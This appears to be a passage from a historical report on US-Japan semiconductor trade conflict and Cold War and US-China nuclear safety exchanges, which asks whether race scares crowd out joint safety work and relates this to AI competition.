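Garvey's *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (2020) draws lessons from the episode for the United States and China, but the phrase "arms race" does not fit the episode well. The United States and Britain changed their plans because of Japan, while MITI kept to the stages it had laid out in advance and spent no more than foreigners had expected. ICOT does not seem to have sped up its work in response to Strategic Computing.

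A more serious limit on the comparison is that nobody proposed a joint effort on AI safety, although MITI offered to cooperate on research. Most people in the competing programs worried that AI would not work, and the expert systems of the 1980s could do little outside the narrow tasks they were built for. A failure at ICOT would not have endangered anyone in California. Ornstein and his coauthors did identify a serious danger, but it came from American weapons, and Japan could not have reduced it by signing an agreement. The Soviet Union would have been the obvious partner for talks about computers and nuclear war.

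The Fifth Generation project cannot show whether a race scare displaces joint safety work, because there was no such work to displace. Even its record on ordinary scientific cooperation may be a poor guide to how two military rivals would behave when neither lets the other into its laboratories, since Japan was an American ally and foreigners could visit the project's research institute.

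## The US-Japan semiconductor dispute, 1985 to 1996

In 1978, American companies made about 70 percent of the world's DRAMs, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is working on. By 1986 they made about 20 percent, and Japanese companies made about 75 percent. This loss had already happened, whereas the Soviet missiles of 1961 and the thinking machines of the Fifth Generation project had existed mainly in forecasts. In response, the United States imposed its first large postwar trade sanctions on Japan, set minimum prices for Japanese chips, and paid half the cost of a research consortium that excluded Japanese companies. In 1996 the two countries' chipmakers agreed to found a joint council, and three years later they used it to set a limit on their factories' greenhouse gas emissions.

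### Why Japanese companies won

One company's DRAM works as well as another's, so buyers choose by price and reliability. In the 1970s and 1980s, a chip with more capacity came out about every three years. The 16K chip, which stored about 16,000 bits, appeared in 1976, the 64K in 1979, the 256K in 1982 and the one-megabit in 1985. Irwin (1996) explains in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* that this made the business risky because a company had only a few years to earn back the cost of its research and factory before the next chip replaced its product. Each additional chip cost little to make, so in a slump companies kept their factories running and cut prices. They also learned to make chips more cheaply as they produced more, which favored whoever built up volume first.

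Unlike Japanese companies, American companies cut investment during recessions. After the slump of 1974–75, American producers were slow to add capacity. They could not meet demand when it surged a few years later, and by 1979 Japanese companies had 40 percent of the market for 16K chips. The same thing happened in the recession of 1981–82, and Japanese companies took 70 percent of the market for 64K chips. From 1978 to 1985, Japanese companies put about 28 percent of their sales into new plants and equipment, compared with 16 percent for American companies. They could afford to because they were large electronics firms, often with a bank as part owner, while most of their American competitors sold little besides chips.

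Japanese chips were also better. In 1981 Hewlett-Packard reported finding far fewer defects in Japanese 16K chips than in American ones. American producers angrily denied this but later accepted it. A strong dollar made American exports more expensive as well.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which American chipmakers had founded in 1977, blamed the Japanese government. MITI, the industry ministry behind the Fifth Generation project, had spent about $200 million on joint chip research between 1976 and 1979, a sum Irwin considers modest. In 1986 the US government spent about ten times as much on chip research as Japan's did, although mostly for military purposes.

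### The slump of 1985

In 1985 American shipments of small computers fell by 8 percent after growing fivefold in three years, and the market for memory chips shrank by 60 percent. Of the ten American companies that had made 64K DRAM chips for sale, only Texas Instruments and Micron Technology, a small company in Idaho, stayed in the DRAM business.

*The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996) cites a federal working group's calculation that weak demand caused three-quarters of the fall in American chip companies' revenue in 1985, and lost market share caused the rest. Japanese companies also lost money and laid off workers, and their share of American DRAM purchases fell from 29 percent in 1983 to about 14 percent in 1985. But many Americans thought Japanese companies had cut prices to destroy their competitors.

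The Commerce Department found that Japanese companies were dumping, which ordinarily means selling abroad at an unfairly low price. It found that they were charging about 21 percent too little on average for 64K chips, and its preliminary figure for larger DRAMs was about 40 percent. The department compared the American price with an estimated fair price that included a profit of at least 8 percent, rather than with what a chip cost to make, so a company could be guilty of dumping even if it made money on every chip. The one Japanese company that supplied profit figures the department could check had earned more than 8 percent on its 64K chips, so the department assumed the same higher profit for the others.

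### Fears for the military

In February 1987 the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, sent the defense secretary a report on "semiconductor dependency" by a task force that aerospace executive Norman Augustine had chaired. The board warned that "our capability to field technologically superior weapons may soon be dangerously diminished" (quoted in McCarten, *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*). It proposed that the Pentagon spend $2 billion over five years on a joint research institute with industry and on other programs. If Japan made the next generation of advanced chips, the armed forces would have to choose in the 1990s between buying foreign chips and settling for second-best weapons, according to *The Uncertain Lifeline* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

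The fear was that if the United States lost the memory chip market, it would also lose the rest of the chip industry, then computers, and finally its military advantage. Companies learned to make advanced chips by producing simple ones in huge numbers, and American weapons depended on superior electronics, which depended on chips. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Our Endangered Industrial Base* (1987) predicted that American forces would depend on foreign suppliers for critical capabilities within a decade.

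Most American chip companies never went back to making DRAM memory chips, but they did well in microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. Microprocessors were harder to copy and more profitable. From 1988 to 1992, the market for microprocessors and similar chips grew by more than 20 percent a year, while the memory market grew by about 7 percent a year.

The worry about dependence was better founded, since the United States did come to rely on foreign memory chips. In 1989 the Japanese politician Shintaro Ishihara wrote that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. But Japan depended on the United States for defense and never tried this. By the mid-1990s Samsung, a South Korean company, had overtaken Toshiba as the largest DRAM producer, which gave buyers an alternative to Japanese suppliers.

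### The 1986 agreement

In June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association asked the US government to act against barriers to American chips in Japan, and Micron filed a dumping complaint. Other companies filed complaints too, and in December the Commerce Department, unusually, opened a case of its own. Clyde Prestowitz, a Commerce official who supported the industry, had recommended this as "shock treatment." Japan faced heavy duties unless it negotiated, and the two governments reached an agreement on July 30, 1986, shortly before the deadline.

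The agreement had three main parts. The Commerce Department would calculate a minimum American price for each Japanese company every quarter, based on that company's costs. Japan would monitor prices in other countries to prevent dumping there. Japan would also encourage its companies to buy more foreign chips. In a secret letter, Japan's government recognized the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would have slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market in five years, but did not promise that they would. American officials treated the letter as a commitment, while Japanese officials said it was not one.

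SIA representatives often waited in a room next to the talks to tell American negotiators what they would accept. *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* (Bown 2020) contrasts the industry's leading role in the 1980s with its reluctance in the more recent conflict with China. In 1986, American government economists pointed out that the SIA could not name any current Japanese policy that kept foreign chips out, and they worried that the agreement would create a cartel.

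Japan's trade ministry, MITI, could raise export prices only by getting companies to sell fewer chips, so it issued production forecasts, delayed export licenses and, in February 1987, recommended a 10 percent cut in output. The US Semiconductor Industry Association then accused the ministry of creating artificial shortages. Clyde Prestowitz, a former US trade negotiator, later called it a "supreme irony" that American free-traders had asked Japan to form a cartel.

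### How a price floor works

Suppose a 256K chip would sell for $2.00 in an open market, and a price floor raises this to $2.80 in the United States. A computer with one megabyte of memory needs 32 of these chips, so an American company pays $89.60 for the memory in each computer instead of $64.00. If it makes 100,000 computers a year, the floor costs it $2.56 million a year. Unless the floor also applies in Taiwan, a company that builds the same computer there can still buy chips at $2.00 and undercut the American company.

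Now suppose a Korean company has just opened its first memory factory and spends $2.40 on each chip. At the open-market price it would lose 40 cents a chip, or $4 million on ten million chips. At $2.80 it would make $4 million. The floor applies only to Japanese companies, so the Korean company could also charge $2.70, take customers from them and still make a profit while it got better at making chips.

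Actual prices moved in this direction. In August 1986 the Commerce Department issued its first price floors, using old production data, and by late September the American price of a 256K chip had almost doubled. The price fell the next quarter because the department had better data. Chips were still cheap in other countries, and there were stories of people flying them to Canada or Mexico and smuggling them across the border by car. A trunk could hold about 25,000 chips, so a difference of $2 a chip was worth $50,000 a trip.

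The price rose again, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, which added about $42 to the cost of a megabyte. Irwin attributes this mainly to a boom in computer sales, although the production cuts contributed. Higher prices sped up the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. In 1992 Micron filed a dumping complaint against the Korean companies too.

Irwin reports a rough estimate by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that the agreement gave American chipmakers $260 million and about 2,300 jobs, and foreign chipmakers $835 million. They put American buyers' losses at $1.2 billion, or more than $500,000 for each job gained. Another rough calculation suggests that one computer-making job was lost for each DRAM-making job saved. A policy meant to weaken Japanese chipmakers thus gave them more money to invest in the next generation of chips.

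### Tariffs on an ally

By early 1987 American officials believed that Japan was breaking the agreement. Foreign companies had 8.6 percent of the Japanese market in the second half of 1986, barely more than before, and chips were still cheap in other Asian countries. In March the CIA lured sales agents for Oki, a Japanese chipmaker, into selling below the minimum price in Hong Kong, and American officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators. The Senate voted 93 to 0 for a resolution calling for enforcement.

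On April 17, President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. His administration attributed $135 million of this to dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress in the Japanese market. It chose goods that Americans could mostly buy from other suppliers.

The administration had allowed less than a year for a change that the agreement described as "gradual." The foreign share of the Japanese market had risen to 9.0 percent in the first quarter of 1987, but nobody knew this until preparations for the tariffs were well under way. The tariffs made Japanese companies more willing to follow MITI's instructions, and according to some reports, MITI was secretly pleased. Reagan lifted the tariffs imposed over dumping by November 1987, but the rest stayed until 1991.

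### Fujitsu and Fairchild

The scare also affected who could own an American chip company. In October 1986 the Japanese computer maker Fujitsu agreed to buy about 80 percent of Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the companies that had started Silicon Valley. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger objected, partly because Fairchild supplied the military. Fujitsu dropped the deal in March 1987, and National Semiconductor, an American competitor, bought Fairchild later that year for much less than Fujitsu had offered.

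Fairchild already had a foreign owner, the French-controlled oil services company Schlumberger, which had bought it in 1979. Officials were therefore objecting to a Japanese owner more than to a foreign one. One argument for the distinction was that Fujitsu competed with American chip and computer makers, while Schlumberger did not. But Fairchild was losing money, and Fujitsu was offering to invest in it.

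The administration had pressured Fujitsu without a clear legal power to stop the sale. Congress created one in 1988 with the Exon-Florio amendment, which lets the president block a foreign takeover that threatens national security. George H. W. Bush was the first president to use this power, in 1990, when he ordered a Chinese state company to sell the Seattle aircraft parts maker it had bought. Congress had passed the law largely out of fear of Japan, but it became a way to keep out Chinese buyers, and presidents still use it.

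### Sematech

In 1987 American chip companies formed Sematech, a consortium in Austin, Texas, which had 14 members by 1988. It aimed to improve the machines and methods that companies used to make chips, and sold no chips itself. Members paid 1 percent of their chip sales, up to $15 million a year, and the Defense Department contributed up to $100 million a year, about half the budget. In a 1989 government report, the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH said that the consortium would help the military mainly by strengthening the electronics industry as a whole.

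Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked whether Sematech made its members spend more or less on research. Companies often underinvest in research that their competitors can copy. If Sematech committed its members to doing more of this research, their total research spending should have risen, and a subsidy might have been justified. If Sematech mainly let them share results instead of each doing the same experiments, their spending should have fallen, and they would have had good reason to fund Sematech themselves.

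Irwin and Klenow compared Sematech members with other American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for industry-wide changes. They estimated that membership lowered research spending by about 1.4 percent of sales. The members in their sample sold $20.7 billion worth of chips in 1991, so the reduction came to about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending. Irwin and Klenow concluded that members had mostly been sharing research. They could not say much about whether Sematech had raised productivity, which varied too much from year to year.

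Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited* casts doubt on the estimate. They reran the calculations with the original data and could not reproduce some of them. In one, a reported drop in research spending of about 1 percent of sales became almost zero, although a version that gave more weight to large companies held up. They also found that 12 of the 71 companies in the sample did not make or design chips. After they corrected the sample and added later years, they found some signs that members had cut research spending, but the results varied widely with the method. They also argued that a cut would not prove the subsidy was wasted. For example, sharing the cost of early research might let companies afford a later project that none would have started alone.

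Sematech's members kept paying after the subsidy ended in 1996, and at higher rates than before, which is good evidence that it was useful to them. It does not show that they needed public money, except perhaps to get started.

Sematech also turned down a Japanese applicant in 1988. Irwin and Klenow say it was Hitachi's American subsidiary, while Flamm and Wang say it was NEC, which had an American factory. Here the race scare clearly blocked joint research, though not research on safety. The exclusion ended when new factories became too expensive. In 1995 Sematech decided to work with foreign companies on larger silicon wafers, and in 1998 it set up International Sematech for such projects. According to *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors*, no country had the resources to develop the next generation of chips alone.

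### Did the measures work?

Defenders of these policies say they gave American companies time to recover and opened the Japanese market. American companies did regain the largest share of world chip sales in the early 1990s. A speaker in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* said Sematech had met its technology goals and was still attracting more investment from its members.

The claim about buying time is hard to reconcile with what the price floors covered. They applied mainly to DRAMs, which only two American companies, Micron and Texas Instruments, still made for sale. Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and DRAMs may have supplied as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988. But no other American company returned to the business. Several companies planned a joint venture called U.S. Memories, which collapsed in January 1990 because computer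 makers such as Apple would not promise to buy its chips.

A better argument for the agreement is that its price floors also covered EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off, which Intel and other American companies still made. American chipmakers' share prices also rose when the government announced some of its measures, so investors evidently expected the benefits to reach beyond two companies. Still, EPROM prices did not jump as DRAM prices did, and Irwin concludes that the agreement had little to do with the American recovery. He worked for the president's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986 and 1987, when its economists were among the agreement's critics. But the timing of the move into microprocessors supports him, since companies were leaving DRAMs before the agreement took effect.

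The claim about the Japanese market is stronger.

| Period | Foreign share of Japan's chip market |
|---|---|
| April–June 1986 | 8.5% |
| January–March 1987 | 9.0% |
| July–September 1989 | 13.6% |
| January–March 1991 | 13.4% |
| October–December 1992 | 20.2% |
| Mid-1993 | about 18% |

The foreign share of Japan's semiconductor market had hardly moved in the decade after Japan removed its formal barriers in 1975, but it more than doubled in the six years after the agreement. Irwin attributes the rise mostly to pressure from MITI and to American companies' greater presence in Japan. He finds little evidence that Japanese buyers simply began to need more of the products Americans made best. A weak Japanese economy helped foreign companies reach the target at the end of 1992. Even so, the target probably increased their sales, which the price floors did not do for most of the industry.

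Pressure from American computer makers ended the price floors on chips. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed their own lobby in 1989, and the US trade representative told the computer and chip industries to settle their differences. The industries agreed to drop the floors and keep the market-share target, and the two governments did both in a new agreement in 1991. This time they stated openly in the text that the 20 percent figure was not a guarantee.

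### From market shares to a joint council

The 1991 agreement expired in July 1996. By then foreign companies had well over 20 percent of the Japanese market, and Japan refused to accept another target. On August 2, negotiators in Vancouver agreed to leave most of the work to the industries. The SIA and its Japanese counterpart would set up a council to discuss trade, standards, safety and the environment, and governments would meet regularly to hear its recommendations. The council became the World Semiconductor Council, which first met in 1997. European and Korean chipmakers joined at the start, and Taiwanese and Chinese chipmakers joined later.

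In April 1999 the council addressed perfluorocarbons, gases made of carbon and fluorine. Chipmakers used them to etch patterns into silicon and to clean the chambers used to deposit thin films, and some of the gas escaped unused. Perfluorocarbons trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and some last for tens of thousands of years. The council's members pledged to cut their total emissions to at least 10 percent below 1995 levels by 2010, with a slightly later baseline year for some countries. They reported a cut of 32 percent, although they were making far more chips by then.

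Several things made this easier than a deal on chip prices. The United States and Japan were allies, so neither had to worry that sharing information about its factories would help an enemy. The cuts also did little to weaken the companies' competitive positions. Many of them bought the same machines from the same suppliers, and they could switch to gases that broke down more completely, adjust their processes or burn what was left in the exhaust. They could do this without losing customers or making less advanced chips. Since their main competitors had made the same pledge, they did not have to fear that those competitors would save money by polluting.

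Emissions were also easy to count. A company knew how much gas it bought, and engineers could measure how much each process used up and how much the exhaust equipment destroyed. National associations added up the results and reported them to the council, so nobody had to let a competitor inspect a factory. This relied on companies to report honestly, but they had less reason to cheat than a government hiding missiles. They also had a reason to cut emissions, because the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change covered perfluorocarbons, and governments might otherwise have regulated the gases.

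The pledge came after the scare was over, as Apollo-Soyuz came after the Moon race. American companies had regained their lead and both countries were watching Korea as a competitor, so it is impossible to tell whether the same companies would have made such an agreement in 1987. As far as is known, the dispute did not block an earlier agreement, because chipmakers only began to treat these gases as a climate problem in the 1990s.

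The dispute may even have helped the two industries cooperate on emissions later. American and Japanese chipmakers already had 52 agreements on research, technology and production during the negotiations of the mid-1980s, according to a comment by the economist Andrew Dick published with Irwin's study. The 1986 agreement gave their associations a reason to keep meeting, and Irwin writes that contact between them had grown immensely by 1991. The associations had been filing legal briefs against each other in 1985, but by 1999 they had spent more than a decade arguing over each other's sales figures, and that experience was useful when they had to compare emissions.

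## Nuclear safety exchanges between rivals, 1962 to 1999

On June 6, 1962, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy decided to put locks on the American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO forces. Before the end of the year, a Pentagon official described the locks in a public speech, where Soviet officials could learn of the idea. The United States and the Soviet Union shared safety ideas and signed safety agreements while preparing to destroy each other. By contrast, the chipmakers who agreed to cut their emissions in 1999 came mostly from allied countries and had already settled their dispute. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began a small exchange about guarding nuclear material in the 1990s, when their governments were much less hostile to each other than the United States and the Soviet Union had been. The exchange collapsed within weeks of a spying scare in the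 United States.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Nobody can arm the weapon without the code, which a higher authority holds until it orders the weapon's use. A thief or disobedient officer therefore could not use a locked weapon as its designers intended. Preventing an explosion in a fire or plane crash depends on other parts of the design, not on the lock.

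The American program began with worries about weapons on allied bases. In late 1960, members of a congressional committee toured NATO installations, and their report recommended electronic locks, an idea that Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist from Los Alamos, had studied for them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would fire them. Kennedy had to ask Congress for extra money for the locks, so he could hardly have kept the program secret.

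In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, explained the American locks against unauthorized nuclear launches at an arms control meeting in Michigan. An unauthorized Soviet launch could kill as many Americans as an authorized one, so the United States stood to gain if Soviet weapons had locks too. McNaughton shared the idea and the reason for it, but no designs. Soviet engineers later developed their own locks, though it is unclear how much American hints helped them.

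### Know-how and secrets

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some countries and withheld it from others. The obvious political explanations are that a government helps when relations are good or the danger is great. Ding argues that the technology also matters, because some kinds of help require more know-how and expose more secrets than others.

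The first locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough that a speech could convey the principle. Later locks were part of the weapon's internal design, and engineers learned much of what they knew about them through practice and could not fully write it down. To help a foreign laboratory with such a lock, American engineers would have to work beside its staff, and neither side could say much about the lock without discussing the warhead.

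The country receiving help also takes a risk, since the helper might learn its designs or hide a way to disable its weapons. Pakistani officers feared this when the United States offered help after 2001. Ding therefore expects governments to share simple safety ideas even with enemies, but complex technology only when scientists on both sides already trust one another.

### Four agreements with Moscow

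During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. On June 20, 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, keep it working, and deliver messages promptly to the two leaders. The hotline carried typed text, not speech. Both sides encrypted the messages with a commercially available Norwegian device so that neither had to reveal its own code machines. They first used the line in a crisis in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbors. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship, not to join the war. Leaders used the line again during the 1973 Middle East war.

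The test ban of August 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, and underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. Public alarm about fallout had grown since 1954, when an American test in the Pacific contaminated islanders and a Japanese fishing crew, and the missile crisis made both leaders more willing to compromise. Each side could detect the banned explosions with its own instruments. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race, since both countries carried out hundreds more tests underground. Some of these tests leaked radioactive material, and each government complained about the other's leaks.

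CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) gives two earlier attempts for comparison. It counts the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 as a partial success that later failed, and Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal as a failure. Open Skies would have let the United States and the Soviet Union fly over each other's territory, and the Soviet Union would have given up far more secrecy.

The accidents agreement of September 1971 came out of the strategic arms talks rather than any single event, but the danger was familiar because American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Each government promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each also had to warn the other at once if an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, or unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems,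 could lead to war, and to give advance notice of test missiles that would fly beyond its territory toward the other country.

The little that is publicly known about how the two governments used this agreement isn't encouraging. In November 1979, training data made American warning computers show a Soviet attack. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, protested to President Carter after the false alarm became public. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite mistakenly reported American missiles, and the outside world learned of it only in the 1990s. Each government decided for itself whether an incident was dangerous enough to report, so it could avoid admitting an embarrassing failure. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 could have the same weakness.

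The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 followed years of dangerous encounters between the American and Soviet navies. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The agreement required crews to signal their maneuvers, stay clear of the other side's formations, and stop aiming guns and missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks. The navies also agreed to report incidents to each other through their attachés and to meet every year to review them.

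This agreement has the best record of the four. Serious incidents became less common, and the officers kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Each navy had to reveal almost nothing that the other could not already see from its own ships. But the agreement did not cover submerged submarines or coastal waters, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea.

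### China asks for locks

In 1982 Agnew, who had left Los Alamos to run a private company, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, writes that the Chinese asked Agnew for help with permissive action links and that he took the request to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was shortsighted. The legal argument was also doubtful, because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, and it classes China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, as a nuclear-weapon state.

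Washington was more forthcoming with Moscow in 1962 than with Beijing twenty years later. Ding, who examines a later American refusal in the 1990s, attributes the difference to the kind of help involved. McNaughton had offered the Soviet Union an idea, while China already had the idea and wanted help applying it. Hostility cannot explain the difference, because by 1982 the United States and China were cooperating against the Soviet Union.

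Safer designs might have mattered a good deal in China. In 1994 Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, and his colleagues concluded that Chinese weapons apparently lacked one-point safety. A one-point-safe weapon will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive accidentally goes off at one spot. China seemed to rely on careful handling instead. Hecker's group also thought Russia might already have helped China with locks.

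### The laboratory exchange

After the Soviet Union broke up, American weapons laboratories helped Russian ones guard their nuclear material, and Hecker wanted to know whether China needed similar help. In March 1994 he visited the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian laboratory near Beijing, and found safety and security practices "lax or non-existent." That July the State Department authorized contacts between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. In January 1995 the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia proposed a program to the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and the academy accepted.

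Hecker had wanted to begin with basic science. He believed that researchers who had worked together would trust one another enough to discuss weapons safety later, as Ding's explanation also implies. But most officials in Washington worried about espionage and about possible Chinese links to Pakistani and North Korean weapons programs. So, well before the Cox report ended the exchange, they limited it to arms control and the protection of nuclear material, and American scientists lost many of the contacts they had made.

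In *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), Prindle, who managed Sandia's part of the exchange, describes the projects that went ahead. The largest was a demonstration at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in the summer of 1998, where the two sides set up a working security system around real nuclear material in a vault-like room. The Chinese supplied instruments to measure the material without damaging it. The Americans supplied sensors, an alarm display and software to track the material. Scientists from both countries also wrote a handbook in English and Chinese.

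In August 1997, Sandia and Los Alamos held a workshop in Beijing on how American weapons scientists help their government decide which nuclear exports to control. Eighteen Chinese scientists traveled 28 hours from the weapons laboratories in Sichuan to attend. An academy representative said afterward that Chinese weapons scientists should have a similar role, because they knew which technologies were critical and "the government has to listen to us."

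The Chinese also turned down a 1996 proposal from American scientists to jointly analyze seismic records of mining blasts, so that monitors would be less likely to mistake the blasts for secret nuclear tests. The institute that had conducted China's tests declined partly because the data might help others calculate the power of its past explosions. This fear was reasonable. According to a history published by AFSA, the American diplomats' association, earlier visitors to the Chinese test site had brought back information about its geology and tunnels that let the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more accurately.

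The American side took elaborate precautions. *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique from Stanford University (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), includes a chapter about the exchange, written by Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist. He writes that an interagency group approved every topic, and that counterintelligence officers checked Chinese visitors and briefed American travelers. Visitors could not enter classified areas, except for the director's office, where protocol required it. At its height, the program paid for the equivalent of only two full-time scientists at each American laboratory, and no money went to China.

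### The Cox report

Congress set up the committee behind the Cox report in June 1998, originally to examine how American companies had helped investigate failed launches of their satellites on Chinese rockets. The companies had no State Department licenses for this work, and critics said they needed them. In *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, Representative John Spratt, a Democrat on the committee, recalls an unfounded rumor that China had obtained American encryption technology from one crash. But two companies, Loral and Hughes, later paid $14 million and $32 million over export violations.

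In October the committee, under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. It completed a secret report on January 3, 1999, and released a public version on May 25. The report's most alarming claim was that China had stolen design information on the neutron bomb and on every warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles.

The main public evidence came from a man who walked into a CIA office in Taiwan in 1995. He provided a secret Chinese document with information about the W-88, the warhead on American Trident submarine missiles. It was never made clear who, if anyone, had sent him. If the document contained more than published information, it showed that China had obtained American secrets, but not where they had leaked from.

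Energy Department investigators concentrated on Los Alamos, and in March 1999 the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen secrets there. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist. Prosecutors charged him with mishandling restricted data, not espionage, and a judge ordered him held in solitary confinement. Lee pleaded guilty to one count in September 2000, and the judge apologized to him. That month the newspaper acknowledged shortcomings in its coverage. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious but says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

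A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the intelligence in April 1999. It concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, including at least basic design information on the W-88, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and found no resulting change in China's deployed missiles. It also wanted the government to assess the contacts between laboratories, which it said might be valuable for safety.

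Johnston and colleagues accused the Cox committee of giving readers no way to distinguish what China had stolen from what it had invented or read in open publications. The committee also made simple mistakes, such as claiming that the United States had never deployed a neutron weapon when it had deployed three kinds. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky complained in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the committee had not weighed any losses against the benefits of scientific contact. The American Institute of Physics (1999) reported that both the committee and the press tended to exaggerate China's nuclear capability.

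Cox replied to such criticism, "We reported only facts," and his office published a rebuttal of the Stanford critique. In the committee's defense, all nine members, four of them Democrats, had approved the report. The Jeremiah panel also confirmed that espionage had occurred, and a presidential advisory board found that the Energy Department had a dismal security record. Some of the evidence remains secret, and the Stanford group admitted that this evidence might support conclusions that looked weak on the public record.

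The committee was right that China had spied, but it had much less reason to think the laboratory exchange was a likely route. The informant brought his document to the CIA in 1995, and the exchange held its first workshops in fiscal year 1996, so the exchange could not have been the source of the information in it. Chinese scientists had visited the American laboratories in the 1980s, but the committee gave no evidence that weapons secrets had leaked during those visits.

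### How the exchange ended

According to Di Capua, the Cox committee asked the U.S. government to assess the exchange program's risks and benefits. The committee did not recommend closing it. China began canceling activities in February 1999, after the committee's conclusions had become known. One Chinese institute said that joint work on monitoring the nuclear test ban would have to wait for a better time. Another postponed a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, who headed arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, canceled a trip to Sandia because a Chinese official's presence at an American weapons laboratory would "inflame passions."

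These cancellations are direct evidence of crowding out, because Sha gave the American scare as his reason. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May might have interrupted the exchange anyway, but the cancellations had started three months earlier. Congress and American government agencies also strongly discouraged further contact.

Several joint projects never began. The two sides had planned to install one of the demonstrated security techniques at a Chinese nuclear fuel plant, work on seismic monitoring, rehearse an inspection under the nuclear test ban, and discuss how to verify an end to the production of material for weapons. The United States also lost its most direct contact with the people responsible for the safety of China's warheads.

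It is less certain that the exchange would have led to safer warheads. Hecker, who did much to create it, believes it could have, but American officials had already refused to let it cover weapons safety. His Chinese counterpart, Hu Side, told him that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related matters. The academy mainly wanted to collaborate on basic science that would help it maintain its weapons without testing. Hecker writes that China learned a great deal from how American laboratories trained people and combined experiments with computer models, so American officials had some reason to worry that even an exchange that revealed no secrets would strengthen Chinese weapons.

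Hecker tried to revive the exchange in 2004. Qian Shaojun, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research, wanted a letter from the American government stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get agreement in Washington on "legal" but not on "beneficial." Hu explained that Qian would not give way because China's famous weapons scientists felt humiliated. Many Chinese people had believed the Cox report and concluded that these scientists had merely copied American work.

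Civilian cooperation recovered much better. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at eleven Chinese facilities with large amounts of radioactive material. In 2016 the United States and China opened a nuclear security training center outside Beijing. Hecker believes that better practices spread from civilian laboratories to military ones, but he cannot be sure because direct contact had ended. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, writes that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. NTI held an unofficial dialogue at the same center in July 2026.

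Ding's explanation accounts for much of what the two countries were willing to share. It is less useful for explaining why the exchange ended, since guarding nuclear material required little disclosure and both sides were pleased with the work. The exchange ended because contact with the other side had become politically dangerous, whatever the subject.

### The Wolf Amendment

Scares about China have also produced laws that outlasted them. While the Cox committee was still working, Congress moved control of satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department. It did so through a rider that, according to Johnston and colleagues, had no committee hearings or floor debate. The rules applied even to American allies and to universities building research satellites. In 2013, Congress let the president relax them for most countries, but not for China.

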